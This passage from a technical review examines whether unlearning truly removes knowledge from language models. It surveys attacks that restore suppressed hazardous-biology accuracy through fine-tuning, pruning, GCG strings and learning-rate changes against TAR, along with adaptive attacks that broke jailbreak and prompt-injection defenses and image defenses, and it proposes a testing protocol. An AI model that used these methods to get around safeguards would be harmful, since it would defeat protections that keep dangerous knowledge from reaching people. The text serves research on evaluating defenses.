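3. A model that never had the knowledge would not do as well under the same attack.

Comparison with a model that never had the knowledge would also expose most failures of the other two premises, because that model would benefit from the same test-taking tricks and teaching. But as Shankar and colleagues note, evaluators of large language models usually have to work without one.

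### Fine-tuning and pruning

Łucki and colleagues tried to undo unlearning in the three versions of Zephyr-7B that they had also attacked with prompts: one treated with RMU, one with DPO and one with NPO. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Here it served as ordinary refusal training. For each hazardous question, the preferred answer was one of 80 refusals and the rejected answer was the correct one. NPO keeps only the rejected half of each pair. Fan and colleagues write its loss as

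$$\ell_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\Big[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log s\Big(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability in the original model, $\beta$ is a constant and $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient of this loss is that of plain gradient ascent multiplied by $2s(\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}))$. This factor is 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$, it has dropped to 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. NPO therefore slows down where gradient ascent would carry on and wreck the model.

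In the fine-tuning attack, Łucki and colleagues used ten texts from the retain set, which covers general biology and leaves out the hazardous material. For comparison, they also used five texts from the forget set. In the pruning attack, they looked for weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general knowledge, and set them to zero. These made up 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model, 2.0% in the NPO model and 2.4% in the DPO model. The original model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions was 64.4%.

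| Method | No attack | Ten retain-set texts | Five forget-set texts | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 62.4% | 54.0% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 57.3% | 50.4% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 47.4% | 40.4% |

Ten harmless texts restored 92% of the accuracy that RMU had taken away, compared with 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO, a form of refusal training, which nobody expects to remove knowledge. With 1,000 such texts, all three models recovered fully. After ten texts, the RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly, and ten texts on general biology can hardly contain the answers to 400 questions on a different subject.

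Pruning seems even safer as evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, since it only sets weights to zero. But the attack uses the forget set to choose which weights to remove, and a choice of 0.9% of seven billion weights could in principle encode about 500 million bits. It seems unlikely that a pruning rule would write answers into a model this way, but pruning a model that never had the knowledge would test this directly.

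### Higher scores without more knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove documents on hazardous biology. These models are the closest thing in the literature to models that never had the WMDP knowledge, so they are useful for judging the test itself.

Always choosing the longest option on the WMDP biology questions gives 46% accuracy. Three other language models, shown only the options, all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The filtered models scored 40% to 41% on the whole set and 34% to 35% on the other 868 questions. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the whole set and 43.2% on those 868.

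A model without the tested knowledge may therefore score about 40% on this test, not 25%. If so, a model that RMU has pushed down to 29.9% scores lower than one that never had the knowledge, and the first ten points of a recovery may only restore ordinary test-taking ability. This comparison is rough, because Zephyr is a different model and the filter may have missed some documents. But the RMU model scores 61.6% after fine-tuning, well above what test-taking ability seems to explain.

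Feng and colleagues found that an attack's result can depend on how the model has to answer. With an enhanced GCG string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took its most probable option letter, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer itself. Their conclusion that such an attack cannot establish that the information is in the model goes too far, because picking the right option about half the time also takes some information, unless the string provides it. But a model that can recognize an answer may not be able to give it, so anyone making a claim about a model's dangerous knowledge should specify which ability they mean.

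O'Brien and colleagues report two cases in which scores rose although there was little to recover. In one, they tuned small changes to the activations until the model answered 32 practice questions correctly. In the filtered models, these changes worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. In the other case, they trained filtered models on biology documents that another language model had rewritten to be false. This often raised the models' scores, although false documents should not teach correct answers.

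### Attacks that teach

Feng and colleagues argue in the most detail that recovery attacks add knowledge to the model. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so it could not have known any of the answers, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. They attribute the rise to accidental regularities in TOFU that let a model guess facts about one author from facts about others. Practice with the question format may also have helped. Either way, a tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have taken it for recovered knowledge.

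They calculate that a prompt can hold the answers itself. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits, so answering 55% of some 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits, and a GCG string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. Because guessing already gets a quarter right, about 380 bits would be enough. But a string can only contain answers that the search had access to, and the answers to the six questions that Łucki and colleagues used amount to 12 bits.

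Feng and colleagues support the calculation with an experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorized the answers, then tuned a string on that model using seven of the questions. Placing this string before the questions raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues interpret this as knowledge passing through the string. It seems more likely that the string helped the ordinary model use what it already knew or cope with the format, since the search again used only a few questions. Either way, the ordinary model gained 14 points with no unlearning to undo, so anyone running a recovery test needs to know how much the same string helps the original model. Łucki and colleagues do not include that figure in their main results.

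Feng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning usually recovers knowledge from fewer examples when its data have the same format as the unlearning data. They therefore want testers to state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack can add, and to report results for several answer formats. They attribute RMU's 62.4% to fine-tuning on the retain set, but it came from fine-tuning on the forget set. The mistake makes little difference, since the retain-set result was 61.6%.

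### Facts that nobody can guess from other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an attack that should not be able to teach the answers. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the right answer had been 1949 instead, a model that has truly unlearned the year should have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance differences in training. In symbols, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning method, removal means

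$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

To estimate this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that a model cannot infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made the model unlearn all of them, then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If the model had only learned to withhold such facts, retraining on some of them should bring back the rest. The unlearning methods they tested were RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. For facts that Llama 3 had learned in its original training, the unlearned model after retraining was at least 88% as accurate as the original model given the same retraining.

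Giving the original model the same retraining controls for any general benefit from practice. But the ratio still includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, for example, a ratio of 88% would mean an accuracy of 57%, but a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, a ratio of 38%. Measured from that 25%, the recovery would be about 80%.

One dataset consisted of random birthdays for invented people, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model. Here they did test the premise about models that never knew the facts, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. An earlier version of the dataset listed a few names twice with different birthdays, and the attack appeared to recover the unlearned facts. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the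 recovery disappeared for every method except RMU.

In some fields, independent facts are hard to find. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) examines family relationships, where unlearning one fact can require unlearning more than ten others from which the model could deduce it. If an attack gets a model to name someone's aunt, the model may have deduced the answer from other family relationships it was supposed to remember, without having stored it separately.

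### Models that never saw the data

For a more direct comparison, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both their filtered models and unfiltered models treated with circuit breaking. Circuit breaking is a close relative of RMU that pushes the activations for hazardous text at right angles to the original ones. The fine-tuning data was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Since the same articles didn't teach the filtered models any hazardous biology, the knowledge that reappeared in the other models must already have been in their weights.

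This experiment satisfies all three premises better than the ten-text attack on Zephyr, for which no filtered version exists. It also makes the Zephyr result more credible by confirming that harmless text can undo this kind of unlearning without teaching the subject.

Training on the forget set is harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology text, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted better than any model with only a safeguard added after training, but this attack supplies the material that the filter had removed. The attack therefore measures how fast a model learns, and a model with hidden knowledge has a head start. Such comparisons are rare because they are expensive. The training runs for this project came under a computing contract of \$476,000.

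### The same outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used much smaller models to test whether such a head start can remain in a model that behaves perfectly. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another on English alone to stand in for a retrained model. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical.

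By any test of ordinary outputs, the bilingual model had now unlearned Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it and the English-only model on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model it had copied. All three models had practically the same outputs before fine-tuning, so the difference had to come from the weights. The bilingual model had also seen twice as much text, which could have made it a faster learner in general. A second experiment, on unlearning multiplication and division, makes this less likely because it gave the same result with both models trained for the same number of steps.

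Lee and colleagues based an unlearning method on distillation, which trains one model to copy another's outputs. They first suppress the knowledge with an existing method such as RMU, then distill the suppressed model into a new one that starts with random weights. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so knowledge that never shows in those outputs isn't transferred. In some cases, the new models relearned the unwanted skill almost as slowly as models that had never had it. The method worked less well when the first step had gone badly, as with RMU in arithmetic.

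Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so a cheaper version damages the suppressed model and repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets the fraction of each old weight to remove. With $\alpha = 0.6$, each old weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. At the strongest setting, the repaired models resisted relearning as well as models trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute. The randomness is not essential, since shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work. But the damage must destroy information throughout the network, and the repair must not restore it.

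### Where the comparison with images weakens

An adversarial example needs no such controls. If the changed image is within the permitted distance and the classifier gets it wrong, the defense has failed, however the attacker found the image. The attacker also leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, whereas a fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights and, with enough training, can teach it information that unlearning had removed.

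The check that Athalye and colleagues based on unlimited attacks is of little use here, because an unlimited fine-tuning attack would also succeed against a model that had never had the knowledge. A successful fine-tuning attack is informative only if the training data do not contain the answers, or if a model that never had the knowledge learns more slowly from the same data than the unlearned model does. Łucki and colleagues similarly count unlearning as a failure if someone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that share little or no information with the target knowledge.

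Prompt and activation attacks, like those that undid RMU, are closer to the image case because the weights stay fixed, but a prompt can still supply the missing knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a biology paper in front of each question, their filtered models answered well. That isn't recovery, because the prompt contained the answer. It is harder to see whether a string of gibberish tokens supplies knowledge, so the tester has to check what information went into making it.

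### Methods built to resist relearning

Newer unlearning methods aim to withstand fine-tuning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain why earlier ones did not. They sort the directions in a model's activation space by how much the activations vary along them. Unlearning mostly changes the directions with high variance, and relearning restores those first. In their simplified theory, the share of the change that an attacker undoes along direction $k$ after $T$ steps is

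$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time the attacker has undone 95% of the change along one direction, a direction with a hundredth of the variance has recovered by only 3%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the high-variance directions before computing the unlearning loss, so training mainly changes the remaining directions. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack on a Llama model that originally scored 64.0% on a selection of WMDP biology questions. MLP Breaking with CIR pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction and filters common patterns out of the training updates.

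| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| NPO | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% |

NPO ended up above the original model, so the attack must have done more than undo the unlearning. Xiao and colleagues do not give the original model's score after the same retraining, which would show how much more. The 3.3-point gap between the last two rows amounts to roughly one question, since only a fifth of the 144 selected questions, or about 29, were used for testing. On cybersecurity, replacing MCU with an older technique that seeks flat regions of the loss gave a slightly better result, 28.5% against 31.6%.

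We would expect a score of 26.4% after the attack if the knowledge were gone, but also if it were still there and the attacker's training had almost no gradient in the directions that matter. The second case would be the equivalent, in the weights, of an obfuscated gradient. It is also the case the theory describes, since slow recovery and weak gradients can explain the resistance even if the information is still present. Xiao and colleagues tried an attack aimed at their own method. The attack trains the activations back towards those of the original model, and it reached only 28.0%. That is some evidence against simple hiding, but they ran no prompt attacks and had no model that had never seen the material.

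### What a failed attack leaves open

One successful attack is enough to show that knowledge is present, whereas a claim of removal covers every possible attack. Probability makes the difference clearer. Let $r$ be the chance that an attack succeeds if the knowledge is there, and $f$ the chance that it seems to succeed if the knowledge is not. A success multiplies the odds that the knowledge is there by $r/f$. A failure multiplies them by

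$$\frac{1-r}{1-f}.$$

A successful attack can be much better evidence than a failed one. With $r = 0.4$ and $f = 0.02$, a success raises the odds twentyfold, but a failure only lowers them to 61% of what they were. If $r$ were 0.95, a failure would lower them to 5%.

Testing a model that never had the knowledge gives an estimate of $f$. Estimating $r$ requires a positive control, a model in which the tester knows that the knowledge is present but hidden. To build one, Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze that half and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays while keeping others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, although the frozen layers must still have contained them. Their attack raised accuracy on those birthdays to 83%.

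The attack can therefore find knowledge hidden in this way. Deeb and Roger warn that it might miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on some facts would not expose the others. In their own test on ordinary random birthdays, two of the three methods kept the attack near the level of a model that had never seen the birthdays, so those methods may have either removed the birthdays or hidden them better.

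Whether an attack succeeds also depends on its settings. Deeb and Roger attacked a model treated with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. With a single badly chosen learning rate, the same attack could have failed and made it look as if RepNoise had removed the information.

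The success of a recovery attack also depends on the training text. Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods and found that NPO and related methods were generally more robust to fine-tuning on part of the forget set, while RMU and related methods were more robust to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. This pattern is not dependable, since circuit breaking is related to RMU but failed quickly when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles.

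## What makes an attack adaptive, and how published evaluations fall short

An attack is adaptive if its designer has worked out how a particular defense stops ordinary attacks and built the attack to get around that. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise by trying many learning rates and training lengths. This made their attack stronger but not adaptive, because anyone could run the same search against any method.

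Running an attack for longer or adding more attacks cannot replace this step. If a defense rounds pixel values, PGD gets no further in 10,000 steps than in ten. A large collection of attacks can also fail for one shared reason. Suppose a tester runs eight attacks on an unlearned model that still has the knowledge, and each attack has a 40% chance of finding it. If the outcomes are independent, all eight attacks fail only 1.7% of the time. If all eight need the same thing, such as a usable gradient, they succeed or fail together, and the tester sees eight failures 60% of the time.

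An attack that was adaptive against one defense may be useless against another. The enhanced GCG that recovered knowledge from RMU compares activations at layers 5 to 7, where RMU makes its changes. Against a method that changes only layer 20, the compared activations would be identical, so that part of the loss would be zero from the start.

### Thirteen defenses tested with adaptive attacks

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of image defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They then used existing techniques to attack thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its designers had claimed. A common mistake among the designers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier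 defense without considering how the new defense differed.

Tramèr and colleagues describe what their own attacks had in common:

- They kept each attack simple. They began with something close to plain gradient descent and added to it only when it failed, because the cause of a failure is easier to find in a simple attack.
- They attacked the whole defense where they could, including its preprocessing, and left out loss terms they did not need.
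- In complicated defenses they looked for the one or two components that mattered most and aimed at those.
- They changed the objective when another was easier to reach, for example by imitating an ordinary image of a different class.
- They made sure that a higher loss meant a better attack. Without this, even a perfect search can reach its goal and still fool nobody.
- They tried several search methods, including ones that use no gradient, and gave them enough steps and restarts.

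Plain GCG, which aimed only for the opening words of an answer, broke the rule about the loss when researchers used it on RMU.

The same mistake can spoil an attack that handles randomness correctly. One of the thirteen defenses was a detector that adds random noise to an image many times and rejects the image if the class scores shift in an unusual way. Its designers had tested it using PGD with EOT, with little success. But PGD raises the loss as far as it can, so it makes images that the classifier mislabels with abnormally high confidence, and the detector notices this. Averaging over the noise does not help. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and looked for a changed image $x'$ with matching class scores $z$, by minimizing

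$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|^2.$$

The detector caught 10% to 17% of these images, depending on its settings, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. When the attackers applied EOT to the new objective, the detector caught none.

### A full example: k-Winners-Take-All

The designers of k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) set out to make the gradient useless. In each layer, the network keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero:

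$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version in which $k$ was a tenth of the layer's size. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are among the largest, and the output then jumps.

The designers reported 13.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels. They ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. They also made adversarial images on a separately trained copy of the network and tested them on the defended one, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks trained from different starting weights can differ greatly inside, and images tuned to one often fail to fool the other.

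The attackers first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated erratically, and adversarial images seemed to turn up by chance. They then plotted the loss while moving an image by at most 0.1% in a random direction. The loss stayed nearly constant, jumped, and stayed nearly constant again. The gradient gives only the slope of the current plateau and doesn't reflect the jumps, so the attackers had to estimate the slope over a wider region.

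One way to do this is to blur the loss with random changes $\delta$ drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The slope of the blurred loss is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\delta\,L(f(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

The right-hand side uses only values of the loss, so it accounts for the jumps. (Tramèr and colleagues print a formula that averages gradients instead, which would miss the jumps, but they describe the method as comparing losses at separate points, which is probably what they did.) With 20,000 random changes per step, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second.

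This averaging resembles EOT, but k-WTA is deterministic. The attackers added the noise themselves to smooth a jagged loss. The second result also means that k-WTA did harm, since another CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at about the same limit.

### A standard suite and its limits

In 2024, a new image defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere seemed to avoid the failures of earlier defenses. It makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the class scores from several layers of the network. It combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which normalizes the scores and takes the third-highest for each class, so fooling one or two layers should not determine the predicted class. The designers had tested the defense with AutoAttack. They had also run an attack that could change a blank image by any amount, and it produced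 recognizable pictures of the target class, which suggested that the gradients were useful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) built up their attack step by step in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The table gives the remaining accuracy on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
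| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps and draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The third attack made adversarial images on a copy of the defense that used a plain average instead of CrossMax, then tried them on the real defense. CrossMax had been spoiling the gradient, and this change alone lowered the real defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points.

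Zhang and colleagues report that AutoAttack reached 52% success on CIFAR-100, compared with over 85% for their own adaptive attack. This understates the difference, because both figures include the 36% of images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only 16 points, while the adaptive attack lowered it by 50.

A positive control would have shown that the test was weak before anyone wrote a better attack. Zhang and colleagues ran one by retraining the classifier's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The designers' attack should have found one every time, but it did so in only 60% of cases.

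The attackers also made a mistake in the first version of their report, where a bug let the changes to an image grow to ten times the permitted size. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a program independent of the attack.

### Defenses for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found similar problems in tests of language models. They studied 12 defenses against jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's rules, and prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose attacks for each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The success rate against one defense rose from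 a reported 2% on a standard set of attacks to 96%. Against circuit breaking, the relative of RMU, they reached 100%, though they counted harmful answers and did not test for unlearned knowledge.

One of their results helps separate the effect of knowing the defense from that of sheer effort. MELON is a defense that runs a model twice and looks for suspicious similarities in its behavior. An automated search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and adding the defense's description and code raised that to 95%. Most of the success therefore came from a strong search that received feedback on every attempt. Such a search can get around a defense by trial and error, without a description of how it works.

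### When the attack is random

When a safeguard is built into a model's weights, the randomness can come from the attack. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined RepNoise and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR disrupts the activations for hazardous text much as RMU does, then adjusts the weights further to try to prevent fine-tuning from undoing the change. Its designers reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

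Qi and colleagues repeated three of the attacks that TAR's designers had run, using the designers' code and five random seeds per attack. In the designers' tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. Over five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before unlearning. The designers' numbers fell within the range of the new runs, so their results were accurate but came from too few runs. If an attack works with 40% of seeds, a single run has a 60% chance of missing the weakness, while five runs have an 8% chance.

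The original tests of RepNoise always presented the training examples in the same order, so they had no randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the most harmful model from five runs was about as harmful as an undefended model at two of the three learning rates.

They then looked into why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients were enormous in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and they suspected that the resulting updates wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. The image defenses had also produced exploding gradients, but with respect to the pixels rather than the weights. They raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30 and lowered it slowly afterwards. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the accuracy every time. This change was adaptive because it followed from an explanation of how TAR worked, whereas changing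 the seed had only repeated an existing attack. The same settings also recovered much of the accuracy when the training text came from the retain set, which is better evidence that TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

Even without fine-tuning, an early version of TAR went from chance level to more than 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's chat format and read the answers from its full text. This is weaker evidence, because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test.

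TAR's original evaluation tested it against 28 adversaries, most of them fine-tuning with different settings, and reported that it resisted them well on average. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, and the evaluation's own figures show that one of the 28 did. That attack used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Later work widens these tests. *TamperTest* measures a model's behaviour throughout fine-tuning, not only before and after. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that testing only harmful fine-tuning is incomplete, because someone who runs an open model can change its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

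### BLADE and its four types of attack

Recent unlearning papers include more attacks than earlier ones did, but the attacks are still mostly general ones. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, train a model to be uncertain about every token of a forgotten answer. Their forgetting loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;\tau\log V - H(p_t)\big),$$

where $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at position $t$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\tau = 0.7$. Once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, the loss for that token is zero and training leaves it alone. The method repairs the model on the retain set between forgetting steps. It makes all its changes through LoRA, so each weight matrix becomes

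$$W' = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

with the original $W_0$ frozen, two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ to train, and a fixed scaling factor $\alpha/r$.

On TOFU, BLADE resisted four types of black-box attack: reworded questions, two jailbreak templates, membership inference and GCG. The jailbreak templates succeeded about 2.5% of the time, compared with 50% or more against the weakest rival method. GCG recovered none of 25 answers about two forgotten authors and 8% of answers in the tests with larger forget sets. These GCG results are weak evidence because zero successes in 25 questions still leaves a 95% upper bound of 11% on the success rate, and because the search ran for only 200 steps, whereas Li and colleagues ran it for 2,500 against RMU.

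None of the four attacks targets what BLADE does. A search designed for it might put its string before the question and reward any drop in entropy at the start of the answer, because training raised it there. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention as an advantage that disabling the LoRA matrices leaves the original model intact. This allows a simpler attack if a developer releases the matrices separately, since anyone with the weights can switch them off and recover everything. The paper reports no such test, and its claim of resistance concerns users who reach the model through an interface.

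The membership inference result may even count against BLADE. On the measure used, a value near zero means that forgotten examples look like examples the model never saw, and BLADE scored between 50 and 88. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that high positive values nominally indicate excessive unlearning, but take BLADE's good performance on the retain set as a sign that its forgetting was clean. Good retain-set performance doesn't rule out excessive unlearning of the forget set. For the smallest forget set, the retrained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, while BLADE gave them 0.002. An outsider could recognize the forgotten authors by the unusually low probability BLADE gives to correct answers about them.

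BLADE's combined score for forgetting and usefulness fell by an average of 69% after one pass of training on the forget set, in a test with a single seed. The score for a rival method, PDU, fell by 61%. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also reports that relearning is much more aggressive than prompt-based attacks. As in other tests that train on the forget set, neither result can distinguish hidden knowledge from new learning without a retrained model for comparison.

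### Eight attack suites on TOFU

A test can also overstate an attack's success. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran eight suites of prompt attacks on four versions of a Llama model, unlearned with NPO, RMU and two methods related to NPO. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised them when they failed. A third scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against the model before unlearning. One of the four versions had scored a near-perfect 0.999 on TOFU's own test of forgetting.

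By these numbers, unlearning seems to have achieved almost nothing, but the study did not attack a model that had never been trained on the authors. Its leading example is an attack that recovers Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Such a model could have guessed that from the name.

The automatic scoring is another reason for doubt. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, the automatic decision was wrong for three. Two were false answers counted as leaks, including one that gave the wrong professions for an author's parents but scored 0.739. The third was a real leak that scored just under the threshold. Ten chosen examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but retries make false leaks more likely, because each new false answer may pass the threshold.

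The eight suites are also less varied than their number suggests, because all of them are prompts. Gupta and colleagues used the same eight on every method and left gradient-based and multi-turn attacks to future work. The suite that just asks for a factual answer succeeded in 77.5% to 82.5% of cases, which is above the average of all eight suites for three of the four methods. Role-play and false authority therefore explain little of the high success rate. Either the treated models revealed the answers in response to a plain request, or the scoring counted too many responses as successes. Attacking the retrained model with the same prompts would help to tell which.

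### Whether adaptation can be automated

Researchers disagree about how hard such testing has become. Zhang and colleagues think that breaking an image defense now mainly means applying known techniques carefully until one works. Nasr and colleagues consider language models harder to test. Text can't be changed in small continuous steps, as PGD changes pixels, a slight rewording can change the answer completely, and the models that grade the answers can be fooled. They see the work as closer to computer security, where experts write each attack by hand for a specific target.

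Testing unlearning is hard for the same reasons as testing other defenses on text models, and also because a model may correctly guess an answer about an author it was meant to forget. But a tester who has the weights can inspect activations and compare the model before and after unlearning, which makes some claims about its knowledge easier to test than a chat service's defenses.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues went further and stated that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is true of fixed programs. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and four years later AutoAttack missed most of the weakness in Ensemble Everything Everywhere. But the MELON result is a counterexample to the general claim. The search whose success rate rose from 76% to 95% used a language model to revise its prompts, and once that model had information about how the defense worked, it quickly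 found a strategy specific to that defense.

Nasr and colleagues still found human testers more reliable than their automated search, with success rates of 100% and 69% on a selected set of defenses and scenarios. The comparison favours the humans because it pools the attempts of more than 500 competition participants. It also dates from October 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. The agents that Xue and colleagues used to test image generators after unlearning already adapt each test to the result of the last.

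Tramèr and colleagues had a fixed program in mind, whereas an agent can read a defense's code and write a new loss for it. If the agent fails, though, the tester still has to work out whether the defense is sound or the attack was weak. Testing the same agent on a model in which the knowledge is known to be hidden would help.

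## A testing standard for unlearning claims

Even if language-model agents learn to write attacks for almost any unlearning method, somebody still has to decide what a failed attack proves. As of July 2026, Shankar and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark that tests unlearned models against white-box attackers who adapt to the method. The failures of past evaluations suggest a protocol with seven steps:

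1. Name the claim (influence, knowledge or access) and the threat model.
2. List every source of randomness, when the draw happens and who can repeat it.
3. Attack a version with fixed noise.
4. Design at least one attack on the method's own mechanism.
5. Sample the answers repeatedly.
6. Run the same attacks on a retrained model, or on another model that never saw the material.
7. Publish the code and weights where that is safe.

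### Stating the claim

Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute. If a developer claims that a model has forgotten hazardous biology, for example, a critic could train the model on a biology textbook and declare the claim false, while the developer could dismiss any successful prompt as unrealistic.

A testable unlearning claim might specify an attacker who can send 10,000 prompts and choose the temperature but cannot see the weights. The developer would then claim that, on a given set of questions, this attacker gets no more correct answers from the unlearned model than from one that never saw the material. Critics have to keep to the same limits. An attack that uses the weights may reveal something important, but it does not refute this claim.

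### Listing and fixing the randomness

Randomness can enter at several points, and each calls for a different test:

| Source | Time of the draw | Who can redraw it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU's target vector | Once, before unlearning | The developer | Repeat the unlearning with several vectors |
| Noise added to prompts | Every query | Any user who repeats a prompt | Fix the noise, attack, then restore it |
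| Choice of tokens | Every token | Any user, unless decoding is greedy | Sample many answers |
| Starting noise of an image generator | Every picture | Any user; someone with the weights can also choose it | Try many seeds |
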